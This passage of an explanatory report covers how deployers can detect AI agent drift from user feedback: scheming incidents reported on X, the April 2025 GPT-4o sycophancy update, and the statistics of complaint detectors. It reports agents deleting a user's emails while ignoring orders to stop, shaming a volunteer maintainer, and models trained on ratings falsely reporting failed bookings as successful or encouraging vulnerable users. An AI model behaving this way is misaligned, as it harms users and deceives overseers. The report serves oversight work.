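Heavy users can have the same effect without any campaign. Someone who runs an agent all day meets more faults than an occasional user and is more likely to know how to report them. Twenty such people sending five reports a week would account for all 100, and the count would drop whenever a few of them went on holiday. A deployer can guard against this by counting the people who report as well as the reports. It shouldn't discard the heavy users' reports, though, because people who give an agent similar work every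 day are well placed to notice a change.

Another problem with public posts is that many can describe the same incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 895 posts with credible evidence of misbehaviour, of which 112 concerned a single case. In that case, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring orders to stop.

To count each case once, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were at least somewhat similar. These automatic steps wrongly combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data, and a later review separated them. The review also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although the paper describes two of them as later reports of events already in the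 set. These errors are few compared with the total of 698 incidents. Merging duplicates can't remove posts by people who read about the emails and then shared a mishap of their own.

Some reports are false. A rival, an angry customer or someone who wants attention can doctor a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard public links to a chat as much safer evidence, because users can't alter the conversation behind the link. They instructed their scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, but they accept that some fakes may remain. A deployer can do better by looking for the reported session in its own logs, which exposes invented sessions but not an organised campaign of genuine complaints. To detect a campaign, the deployer has to look for signs such as many similar messages arriving within a few hours.

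### Testing a reported fivefold rise

*Scheming in the wild* also shows how hard it is to interpret a rising count from outside a company. Its authors work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and wanted to know whether AI systems were scheming in ordinary use. By scheming they mean covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. Their count also includes less serious behaviour, such as disobeying an explicit instruction without hiding it.

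One study searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same incident left 698 incidents. On 52 test posts, Opus agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

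The researchers compared the first and last months of the period, using two broader counts as baselines.

| Counted on X | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents with credible evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

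The rise is far too large to be chance, and more posting in general can't explain it, because incidents grew 2.9 times as fast as the posts that passed screening. But people may have changed how they post. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, which the researchers reserve for clear evidence that is partial, concerns minor behaviour or raises some doubt about credibility. With so many cases at the threshold, the count could rise considerably if users began to attach fuller transcripts, and neither baseline would reveal this change.

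Growth in use is an even stronger candidate explanation, since the study has no figure for how many people used agents or how often. If the reporting rate stayed the same, agent use would have to grow by a factor of 4.9 to explain the whole rise. If the reporting rate grew by a factor of 1.7, in line with the screened posts, growth in use by a factor of 2.9 would be enough. Claude Code alone doubled its users between January and mid-February 2026, so a threefold increase in agent use over four months is plausible. OpenClaw also appeared in November 2025 and was behind several of the incidents, including the deleted emails. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected marketing to draw more people into riskier uses of AI, which would raise the number of incidents even if the models stayed the same.

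So the fault rate could have stayed constant while the count rose fivefold, or it could have risen too, since companies released several new models during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say their method can't reliably track changes in a model's propensity to scheme. The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents in the news, notes that these incidents seem to get more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

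Later figures make a steady rise in misbehaviour less likely. The original study found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. The observatory that grew out of this work recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The count must therefore have dropped by about half by June before returning to roughly its old level.

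Growth in use can't easily explain that pattern, because agent use is unlikely to have halved in the spring and doubled again within a month. Publicity might explain the July rise. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes several incidents that surfaced within a few weeks that summer, in which frontier models acted against real systems without authorisation. News of these incidents could have led users to look for similar behaviour and post about it, but nobody has shown that it did. The agents themselves may also have changed.

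The individual posts are more useful than the trend. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, then published a blog post shaming the volunteer who had rejected the code. The volunteer documented the episode and the agent's owner released its instructions, so outsiders could check what had happened. One such case is enough to show that the behaviour occurs outside a laboratory. To estimate how often it occurs, researchers would also need the number of interactions in which an agent could have misbehaved but didn't, which they can't get from posts on X.

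## Changes for the worse that users reward

Too few users report the faults that annoy them, but the reports they do make at least show correctly that the agent has got worse. Other faults please users. An agent that praises poor work, or says that a failed job succeeded, may get better ratings than an honest one, and its deployer would see an apparent improvement. The best-documented case comes from a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear.

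### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated the model by first training it on examples of ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets.

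The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

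The update then went through review. Offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and tracks their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage. These users seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that they were also more likely to come back daily.

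The doubts came from staff who tried the model by hand. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and employees opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the question, and it gave more weight to the users' reaction.

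The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Ratings as a target and as a test

In this episode, user ratings were both a target the model was trained to maximise and a measure used before launch to judge whether the new version was any good.

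Adding user ratings to the training reward can weaken the effect of the main reward signal. In a hypothetical case, a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone, but if user ratings receive 40% of the weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training could then start to favour flattery even though nobody had changed the main signal.

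It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the excessive weight given to exchanges that users liked, whereas OpenAI's own account blames several changes. That account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, which would have separated their effect from that of the other changes.

The ratings failed as a test because the A/B test measured whether users liked the new version, and they did. Training a model to earn good ratings also makes those ratings weaker evidence that it has improved in any other way. A deployer could reduce this problem by using one kind of feedback only for measurement.

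Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took training on ratings much further, with simulated users. In one task, the model acted as a simple agent that had to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error, and the user couldn't see the tool's output. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather.

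In another task, simulated users discussed personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A deployer who read 100 random conversations would find about two affected users on average. The retrained models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

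Williams and colleagues built these users to be exploitable and used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results can't show how often such behaviour arises in real products. But the booking task doesn't depend on gullible users, since anyone who can't see the tool's output might thank an agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

### What users noticed after the launch

User feedback did help after the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including feedback, for two days before it acted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Anyone at OpenAI who read that exchange could see the fault, which an average rating would not have revealed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the share of thumbs-down ratings rose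 that weekend, so it may have learned of the problem mainly from written complaints.

The A/B test and the complaints are compatible. Most users may have enjoyed the flattery a little, which is mainly what an average reflects, while the public posts came mainly from a minority who found it absurd. People who post also see each other's examples, whereas someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and may take the praise at face value.

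However, the complaints led OpenAI to reverse only the last part of a longer change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had gone too far. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. User feedback revealed the sudden increase in sycophancy within days, but it hadn't led OpenAI to stop the smaller increase before it.

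Praise from users had been a sign of that earlier change. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A system that sorted messages into complaints and compliments would have classed these emails as compliments.

By contrast, some users complained when OpenAI made the model less agreeable. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and these users said that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. That could still be about 100,000 people, enough to produce many complaints.

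These users had correctly noticed that the newer models behaved differently, and they felt a real loss of a warmer companion. But the experts who compared how the two models handled mental health found GPT-5 safer, so a deployer would have been wrong to read the complaints as evidence of a general decline. Whether users approved or complained, their feedback showed more reliably that behaviour had changed than whether the change was good.

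### How users rate conversations that could harm them

One bad launch might be a fluke, so it helps to look at ratings across many conversations. *Who's in Charge?* examines disempowerment, its term for when an assistant leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In the study's examples, Claude agrees that a user is the target of a conspiracy, calls a partner "toxic", or writes romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

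The researchers usually couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. Anthropic reports that, among about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, roughly 1 in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

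The team graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

When the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. They fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted value judgements that weren't theirs or taken actions they regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average. This makes sense, because someone who believes a false theory, unlike someone who regrets a message, has no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it.

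These ratings apply to whole conversations, so users may have liked something other than the harmful part. No one knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The study also provides little evidence about coding agents, since fewer than 1% of software conversations had moderate or severe potential for harm.

The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued gradually over several months instead of coming in one step with the release, so its timing is not clear evidence of drift. *Who's in Charge?* mentions other possible causes, such as users becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles or a shift in which conversations they chose to rate.

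In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic model or one that didn't simply take their side. People who got the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also judged themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

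A second experiment, in which 804 people read prepared answers to invented conflicts, found the same 9% difference in quality ratings. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title included three experiments and 2,405 participants. The participants reported what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether they apologised. But random assignment shows that the flattery itself raised the ratings. Other evidence that users reward bad behaviour is thinner. For example, Liu and colleagues found praise in chat logs for complying with an improper request.

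Such preferences don't necessarily carry over fully into training. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, which stands in for human judgement by scoring answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, the model picked the best of 32 generated answers. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random, so it didn't favour such answers, as users appeared to, but it didn't select against them either.

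### What a thumbs-down is still good for

Negative ratings still have some value. OpenAI blamed user feedback for amplifying sycophancy, but wrote in the same account that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The company gives no figure for "usually", but the claim is plausible and fits the evidence from Claude, where ratings dropped once users regretted what they had done. Flattery mostly distorts positive ratings, by earning approval that the answer doesn't deserve.

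A deployer should therefore investigate a rise in thumbs-down ratings, even though the cause may turn out to be a change that users merely dislike, such as GPT-5's colder manner. But a fall in thumbs-down ratings, or a rise in thumbs-up ratings, doesn't show that an update is safe to keep.

### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings after users have learned how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with two shopping assistants built on the same small model. They trained one on ratings given immediately after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the customer had seen the result of a simulated purchase. In both cases, another AI model played the customer and gave the ratings.

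The team then recruited 200 people to shop with the assistants. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about the products because the details were hidden. Shoppers rated the assistant from 1 to 5 as soon as they had decided whether to buy. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and all the shoppers rated the assistant again.

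| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |
| Actual value to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants looked equally good on the first rating, and only the second rating showed which one had misled people. Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen. The assistant can shape that expectation by exaggerating, but exaggeration can't change what the user later finds in the box.

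This is good evidence for outcome-based ratings, but the conditions were favourable. The shoppers learned the truth within one short session, and the researchers could make sure they rated twice. A deployer might wait weeks for an outcome and then hear back from only a few users. Waiting also isn't enough unless the user learns something in the meantime. The Claude users who had adopted false beliefs might give the same high rating a month later.

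It would help to ask an agent's users about facts they can check, such as whether the booking exists or whether the code still works. The deployer of a booking agent could look in the booking system instead of asking. Such checks should work better for agents than for chatbots that give personal advice, because an agent's tasks more often have a verifiable result.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. By August 2025, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Neither statement gives results. The August statement also treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a poor substitute for outcomes, since the sycophantic update did well on daily return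 and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were keener to return to the flattering model.

### Testing the behaviour and reading the comments

A deployer can also measure an unwanted behaviour directly, independently of user approval. After the April episode, OpenAI developed a sycophancy score for answers to conversations that resemble real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with real users, a random sample of responses indicated that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The company could now detect a change that user approval might hide, in the same kind of test that had misled it in April.

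OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so one measure was again both target and test. The model may have learned partly to improve its score without becoming less sycophantic. People could check for this by grading a sample of answers without seeing the score. Sycophancy tests also cover only the behaviours that somebody has thought to look for, and a test for flattery may miss a false report about a booking.

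Written comments can reveal problems that nobody has thought of. In April 2025 the testers' unease and the users' examples both revealed a fault that the averages didn't show, and OpenAI has since committed to letting such concerns block a launch even if the A/B results look good. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than for the other two, because it comes mostly from one episode. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how many good updates the new rule would delay. Reading comments is much less disruptive than delaying a launch, though. Deployers who read them should include the enthusiastic ones, since the emails that reached Altman in March contained no complaints.

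## Turning written corrections and complaints into counts

A popular agent receives far more written comments than its deployer's staff can read. To learn whether a kind of complaint has become more common, the deployer has to convert the comments into a rate, usually with software that labels each one. If the software's mistakes change over time, the rate changes even if users write the same things as before.

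### From messages to a rate

The deployer starts by deciding which messages could contain feedback. A conversation's opening message can't, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The deployer should also drop bot traffic and text that the harness inserts. Pasted error logs need care, since they contain words such as "failed" whether or not the user blames the agent.

If there are too many messages to label, the deployer can label a random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method, which Pinterest uses every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest samples risky-looking items more often and gives each of them proportionally less weight. A deployer that sampled angry-looking messages ten times as often as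 others would count each one a tenth as much. If staff use rules to pick out messages that look worth reading, the deployer can't estimate a rate from those messages unless it knows how likely each one was to be picked.

The deployer then classifies the messages. The simplest classifier is a list of phrases such as "that's wrong" and "undo". It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same message, but it would flag a request to add an undo button and miss a complaint such as "great, now nothing loads". A language model can take the context into account. The classifier for *SWE-chat* combines the two approaches by instructing a language model to favour the pushback label in uncertain cases where the message contains words such as "revert" or "broken".

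Keyword rules and language models also make different errors. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared several ways of labelling why developers had modified code. Keyword rules labelled more changes as bug fixes than human readers did, while language models mostly got the proportions of other categories wrong. A deployer that replaced its keyword rules with a language model could therefore record a drop in bug fixes on the day of the switch.

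Some deployers will add a second check that removes cases the conversation doesn't support, as Tang and colleagues did when they discarded almost half of their records. They also have to merge duplicates. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a fault and each affected user complains three times, there are 150 complaints, or 50 after merging. If the agent then needs one more reminder before it fixes each fault, the complaints rise to 200 but the merged count stays at 50. It's worth keeping both counts, because the merged count shows how many sessions go wrong and the unmerged count also reflects how hard it is to get the agent to fix the fault.

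Finally, the deployer divides the count by the number of sessions or eligible messages.

### How accurately software finds feedback

Researchers test a detector by comparing its labels with those of human readers, who don't always agree with each other. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with chatbots. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated praise from criticism, and 0.60 for the exact type of feedback.

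The team then gave the same conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback (its precision), and it flagged 35.9% of all the messages that contained feedback (its recall). On short excerpts consisting of a request, an answer and the user's reply, precision rose to 100% and recall to 69.2%. The results on whole conversations are the relevant ones for deployers, because that is what they have to search.

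On that harder test, the model's precision was lower than it would have been if it had flagged messages at random. The paper's breakdown of errors implies that about 67% of the messages contained feedback, and that the model flagged 36% of those but 47% of the messages without feedback. With such a detector, the count would fall as real feedback became more common. These figures are probably not exact, because the paper reports a higher accuracy for sorting messages into praise, criticism and neither (55.4%) than for detecting feedback (41.6%). That can't happen if the team scored both tasks on the same messages in the same way.

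Newer models are better at recognising feedback. For *SWE-chat*, researchers tested about ten of them on 100 messages from coding sessions. GPT-5.4 matched the human verdict on whether a message was pushback in 83 cases, and a Qwen model did so in 79. The two human annotators had agreed with each other about 94% of the time. The researchers chose the Qwen model because it was much cheaper, and the classifier has to reread the conversation so far for every message. Pushback in a coding session may be easier to recognise than feedback in general chat, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement since 2024.

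A deployer can't judge from an accuracy of 79% how far to trust a complaint rate. The 21 errors in every 100 labels could be mostly missed complaints, which make the rate too low, or mostly false alarms, which make it too high.

Some dissatisfaction hardly shows in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to identify the user messages that came straight after such an answer, about 17.8% of the 824. Each detector's score was roughly its average precision as it flagged more and more messages, and random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone, and the best methods scored about 33%.

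One of those methods compared each message with the same user's previous one and looked for unusual changes. It could catch, for example, a user who asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and answered the first draft with the single word "SHORTER". GPT-5.1 did worse when it was given the chatbot's previous answer, apparently because it treated a change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, but the low scores are plausible. If an unhappy user moves on to the next request without complaining, there is no complaint for a detector to find. The labels in *SWE-chat* are based only on what a reader can see in a message, so a detector can match them well and still miss many unhappy users.

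A detector can also record a problem under the wrong category. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. The model could also add a note about a suspected bug, which it did in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The model filed 113 of those under brand voice because it had no category for such faults. A chart of failures by category would therefore have suggested a problem with the agent's tone.

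### Repair, training and detection

Researchers disagree about how useful this kind of feedback is. Liu and colleagues call it a noisy learning signal. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. Models trained on the rewrites that used the criticism scored better on a test of short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse in all four on a harder test made from real users' requests.

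Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who had devised the five categories of feedback, replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is a strong signal and that the usual way of scoring answers hides its value. They extracted criticism from real conversations and asked a model whether each piece should apply to every user who asks the same question. The model judged that 47.9% of it should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the verdicts in a sample. The remaining criticism concerned one person's needs, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan.

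The team then had two models revise criticised answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's feedback. Seeing the feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. A model that has seen the complaint has an obvious advantage on a test of whether its revision addresses that complaint. The scoring of these real cases also agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24). However, feedback also helped both models revise answers in which the team had planted an error, and the scoring there was much more reliable (kappa 0.81).

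Don-Yehiya and colleagues next asked a stronger model to compare revisions written with and without feedback, using real cases in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. The stronger model chose the repaired answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Model judges seemed to favour changes of style, and they did worse on problems that a model could not fix without help.

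This could explain some of Liu and colleagues' poor training results, since a language model scored those too. But the 2026 study included no model training, so it isn't evidence that training on feedback works. Its clearest lesson for a deployer is that a language model comparing two versions of an agent may overlook faults that users have pointed out.

Repairing an answer, training a model and detecting a change also require different things from feedback. To repair an answer, a model needs to know what the user wanted, so the remark about vegan pasta is ideal. In training, the lesson should apply to other people too, but the same remark could teach a model to leave the cheese out of everyone's pasta. Feedback doesn't have to meet either condition to help detect a change. If users mention their diets about as often each week, those remarks add about the same number to each week's count,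 and an unusual rise in complaints will still be visible.

Filtering feedback for training can even remove messages that are useful for monitoring. *WildReward* (2026), which turns chat logs into training data, treats users' negative reactions to correct refusals as noise, but a sudden rise in these reactions could be an early sign that an agent is refusing more requests. A filter that keeps only criticism relevant to everyone would also remove "I told you I'm vegan", although hundreds of such messages in one week might mean that the agent's memory had stopped working. Monitoring can still work with a lot of irrelevant feedback, and even many labelling errors, as long as both occur at a constant rate.

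### What detector errors do to the rate

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of messages with a complaint that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of messages without a complaint that it correctly leaves alone. The rate that the deployer sees is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The term before the plus sign is the complaints the detector catches, and the term after it is the false alarms. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 messages a week and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80. The table compares an ordinary week, a week in which complaints really increase, and a week in which only the detector gets worse.

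| Week | True rate | Specificity | Complaints caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0.95 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8.75% |
| More complaints | 6% | 0.95 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 9.50% |
| Worse detector | 5% | 0.93 | 4,000 | 6,650 | 10.65% |

Even in the ordinary week, more than half of the flagged messages are false alarms. When the true complaint rate rises by a fifth, the observed rate rises by less than a tenth, so the change is harder to see. If the detector's specificity falls by just two percentage points, the observed rate rises by more than a fifth, even though users complain no more than before.

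Specificity has such a large effect because most messages contain no complaint, so the detector has many chances to raise a false alarm. The problem is worse for rare faults. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to limit false alarms, while still requiring a minimum recall.

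A deployer that knows both error rates can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the week with more complaints, this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 6%, which is right. But if the deployer still assumes a specificity of 0.95 in the week when it has fallen to 0.93, the formula turns 10.65% into about 7.5%. The deployer then concludes that complaints have risen by half, a larger false increase than the uncorrected counts would show.

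According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. The denominator is zero when a detector flags complaints and ordinary messages equally often, and the true rate then can't be estimated from its flags.

The coffee company had a useless check of this kind, an automatic gate that decided whether each test conversation passed. It was separate from the model that wrote notes. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the model's scores or notes. The gate would have flagged nothing however many other defects there were, so no formula can recover the number of defects from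 its count.

### Telling a changed detector from a changed agent

A detector can change because the deployer edits its instructions or a supplier updates the model behind it, and the effect on its counts can be large. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on the same conversations with an earlier team's instructions and with their own. It detected 1.1 pieces of feedback per conversation with the earlier instructions and 2.1 with the new ones.

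Changing the model can have a smaller effect, or one just as large. When Tang and colleagues reran their whole procedure on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.4, the number of episodes rose only from 340 to 362. But in one policy area at Pinterest, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 percentage points higher recall than Claude Opus 4.6 and a false-alarm rate 6 points higher, which is three times the fall in specificity in the table above.

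The deployer should therefore keep the detector fixed, with the same model version, instructions and rules for selecting and merging messages. If the deployer has to replace the model, for instance because the supplier withdraws it, it can run the old and new detectors on the same messages for a while. It can also relabel earlier messages with the new detector, so the whole series uses one standard.

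Freezing isn't always possible, because a supplier may change a model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that the deployer set aside a fixed set of human-labelled examples before monitoring starts and regularly run the detector on them. Since the examples and their labels never change, any lasting shift in the results must come from the detector.

The collection needs many messages without complaints, because only those can produce false alarms. With 100 of them, a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 means seven false alarms instead of five, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion about the rest of the traffic. With 5,000, the same fall means 350 false alarms instead of 250.

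A fixed collection of examples can't reveal every problem, because a detector may become less accurate even if it doesn't change. If the deployer launches the agent in a new country, the detector may misclassify messages in the local language. If the deployer adds a feature for restoring old files, users will start to write "revert" in ordinary requests. The results on the old examples would stay the same in both cases, so the deployer also needs people to label a random sample of current messages from time to time.

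Dobi and colleagues describe both kinds of check at Pinterest, where people label a random part of each day's sample and the company regularly retests the model on examples labelled by experts. If the measured rate jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send those that affected the result most to experts before they accept the change as real. A deployer that ran these checks in the week with the worse detector would find the new specificity of 0.93. Correcting the observed 10.65% with that value gives 5%, the same true rate as in the ordinary week.

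## How large a change must be before the counts reveal it

The number of complaints varies by chance from week to week, even if the agent stays the same and the detector is perfect. A fault shows up in the counts only if it adds more complaints than chance usually does. Whether it does depends on the amount of traffic, the usual complaint rate and, above all, the share of traffic the fault affects.

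### Calculating the sample size

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of conversations, and a new fault doubles that rate to 2% in the conversations it strikes. If it strikes a share *f* of all conversations, the overall rate rises from *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 to

*p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.01(1 − *f*) + 0.02*f* = 0.01(1 + *f*).

The thumbs-down rates are invented, but we can use two real values for *f*. Anthropic found that a 2025 routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model at first and 16% in its worst hour.

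The deployer compares *n* conversations from before the change with *n* from after it. Chance makes the measured difference between the two rates larger or smaller than the true one. The typical size of this error is the standard error:

SE = √{[*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / *n*}.

The deployer then has to decide how many false alarms to accept. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, it raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If nothing had changed, this would happen in 5% of comparisons.

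It also has to choose the power, which is the probability of noticing a change that is really there. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short of the line about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for *n* gives

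*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²,

which is also the formula behind the online calculator of Select Statistics. When the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, this is 7.84 × 0.01988 / 0.00008², or about 24 million.

| Share of conversations affected | Thumbs-down rate before | Rate after | Conversations needed per period |
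|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1% | 1.008% | 24 million |
| 16% | 1% | 1.16% | 65,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The numbers differ so much because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a fault that affects a twentieth as much traffic takes nearly 400 times as many conversations. A long record of normal behaviour helps a little, since a deployer that already knows the old rate almost exactly needs only about 12 million new conversations in the first case.

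### Looking where the fault is

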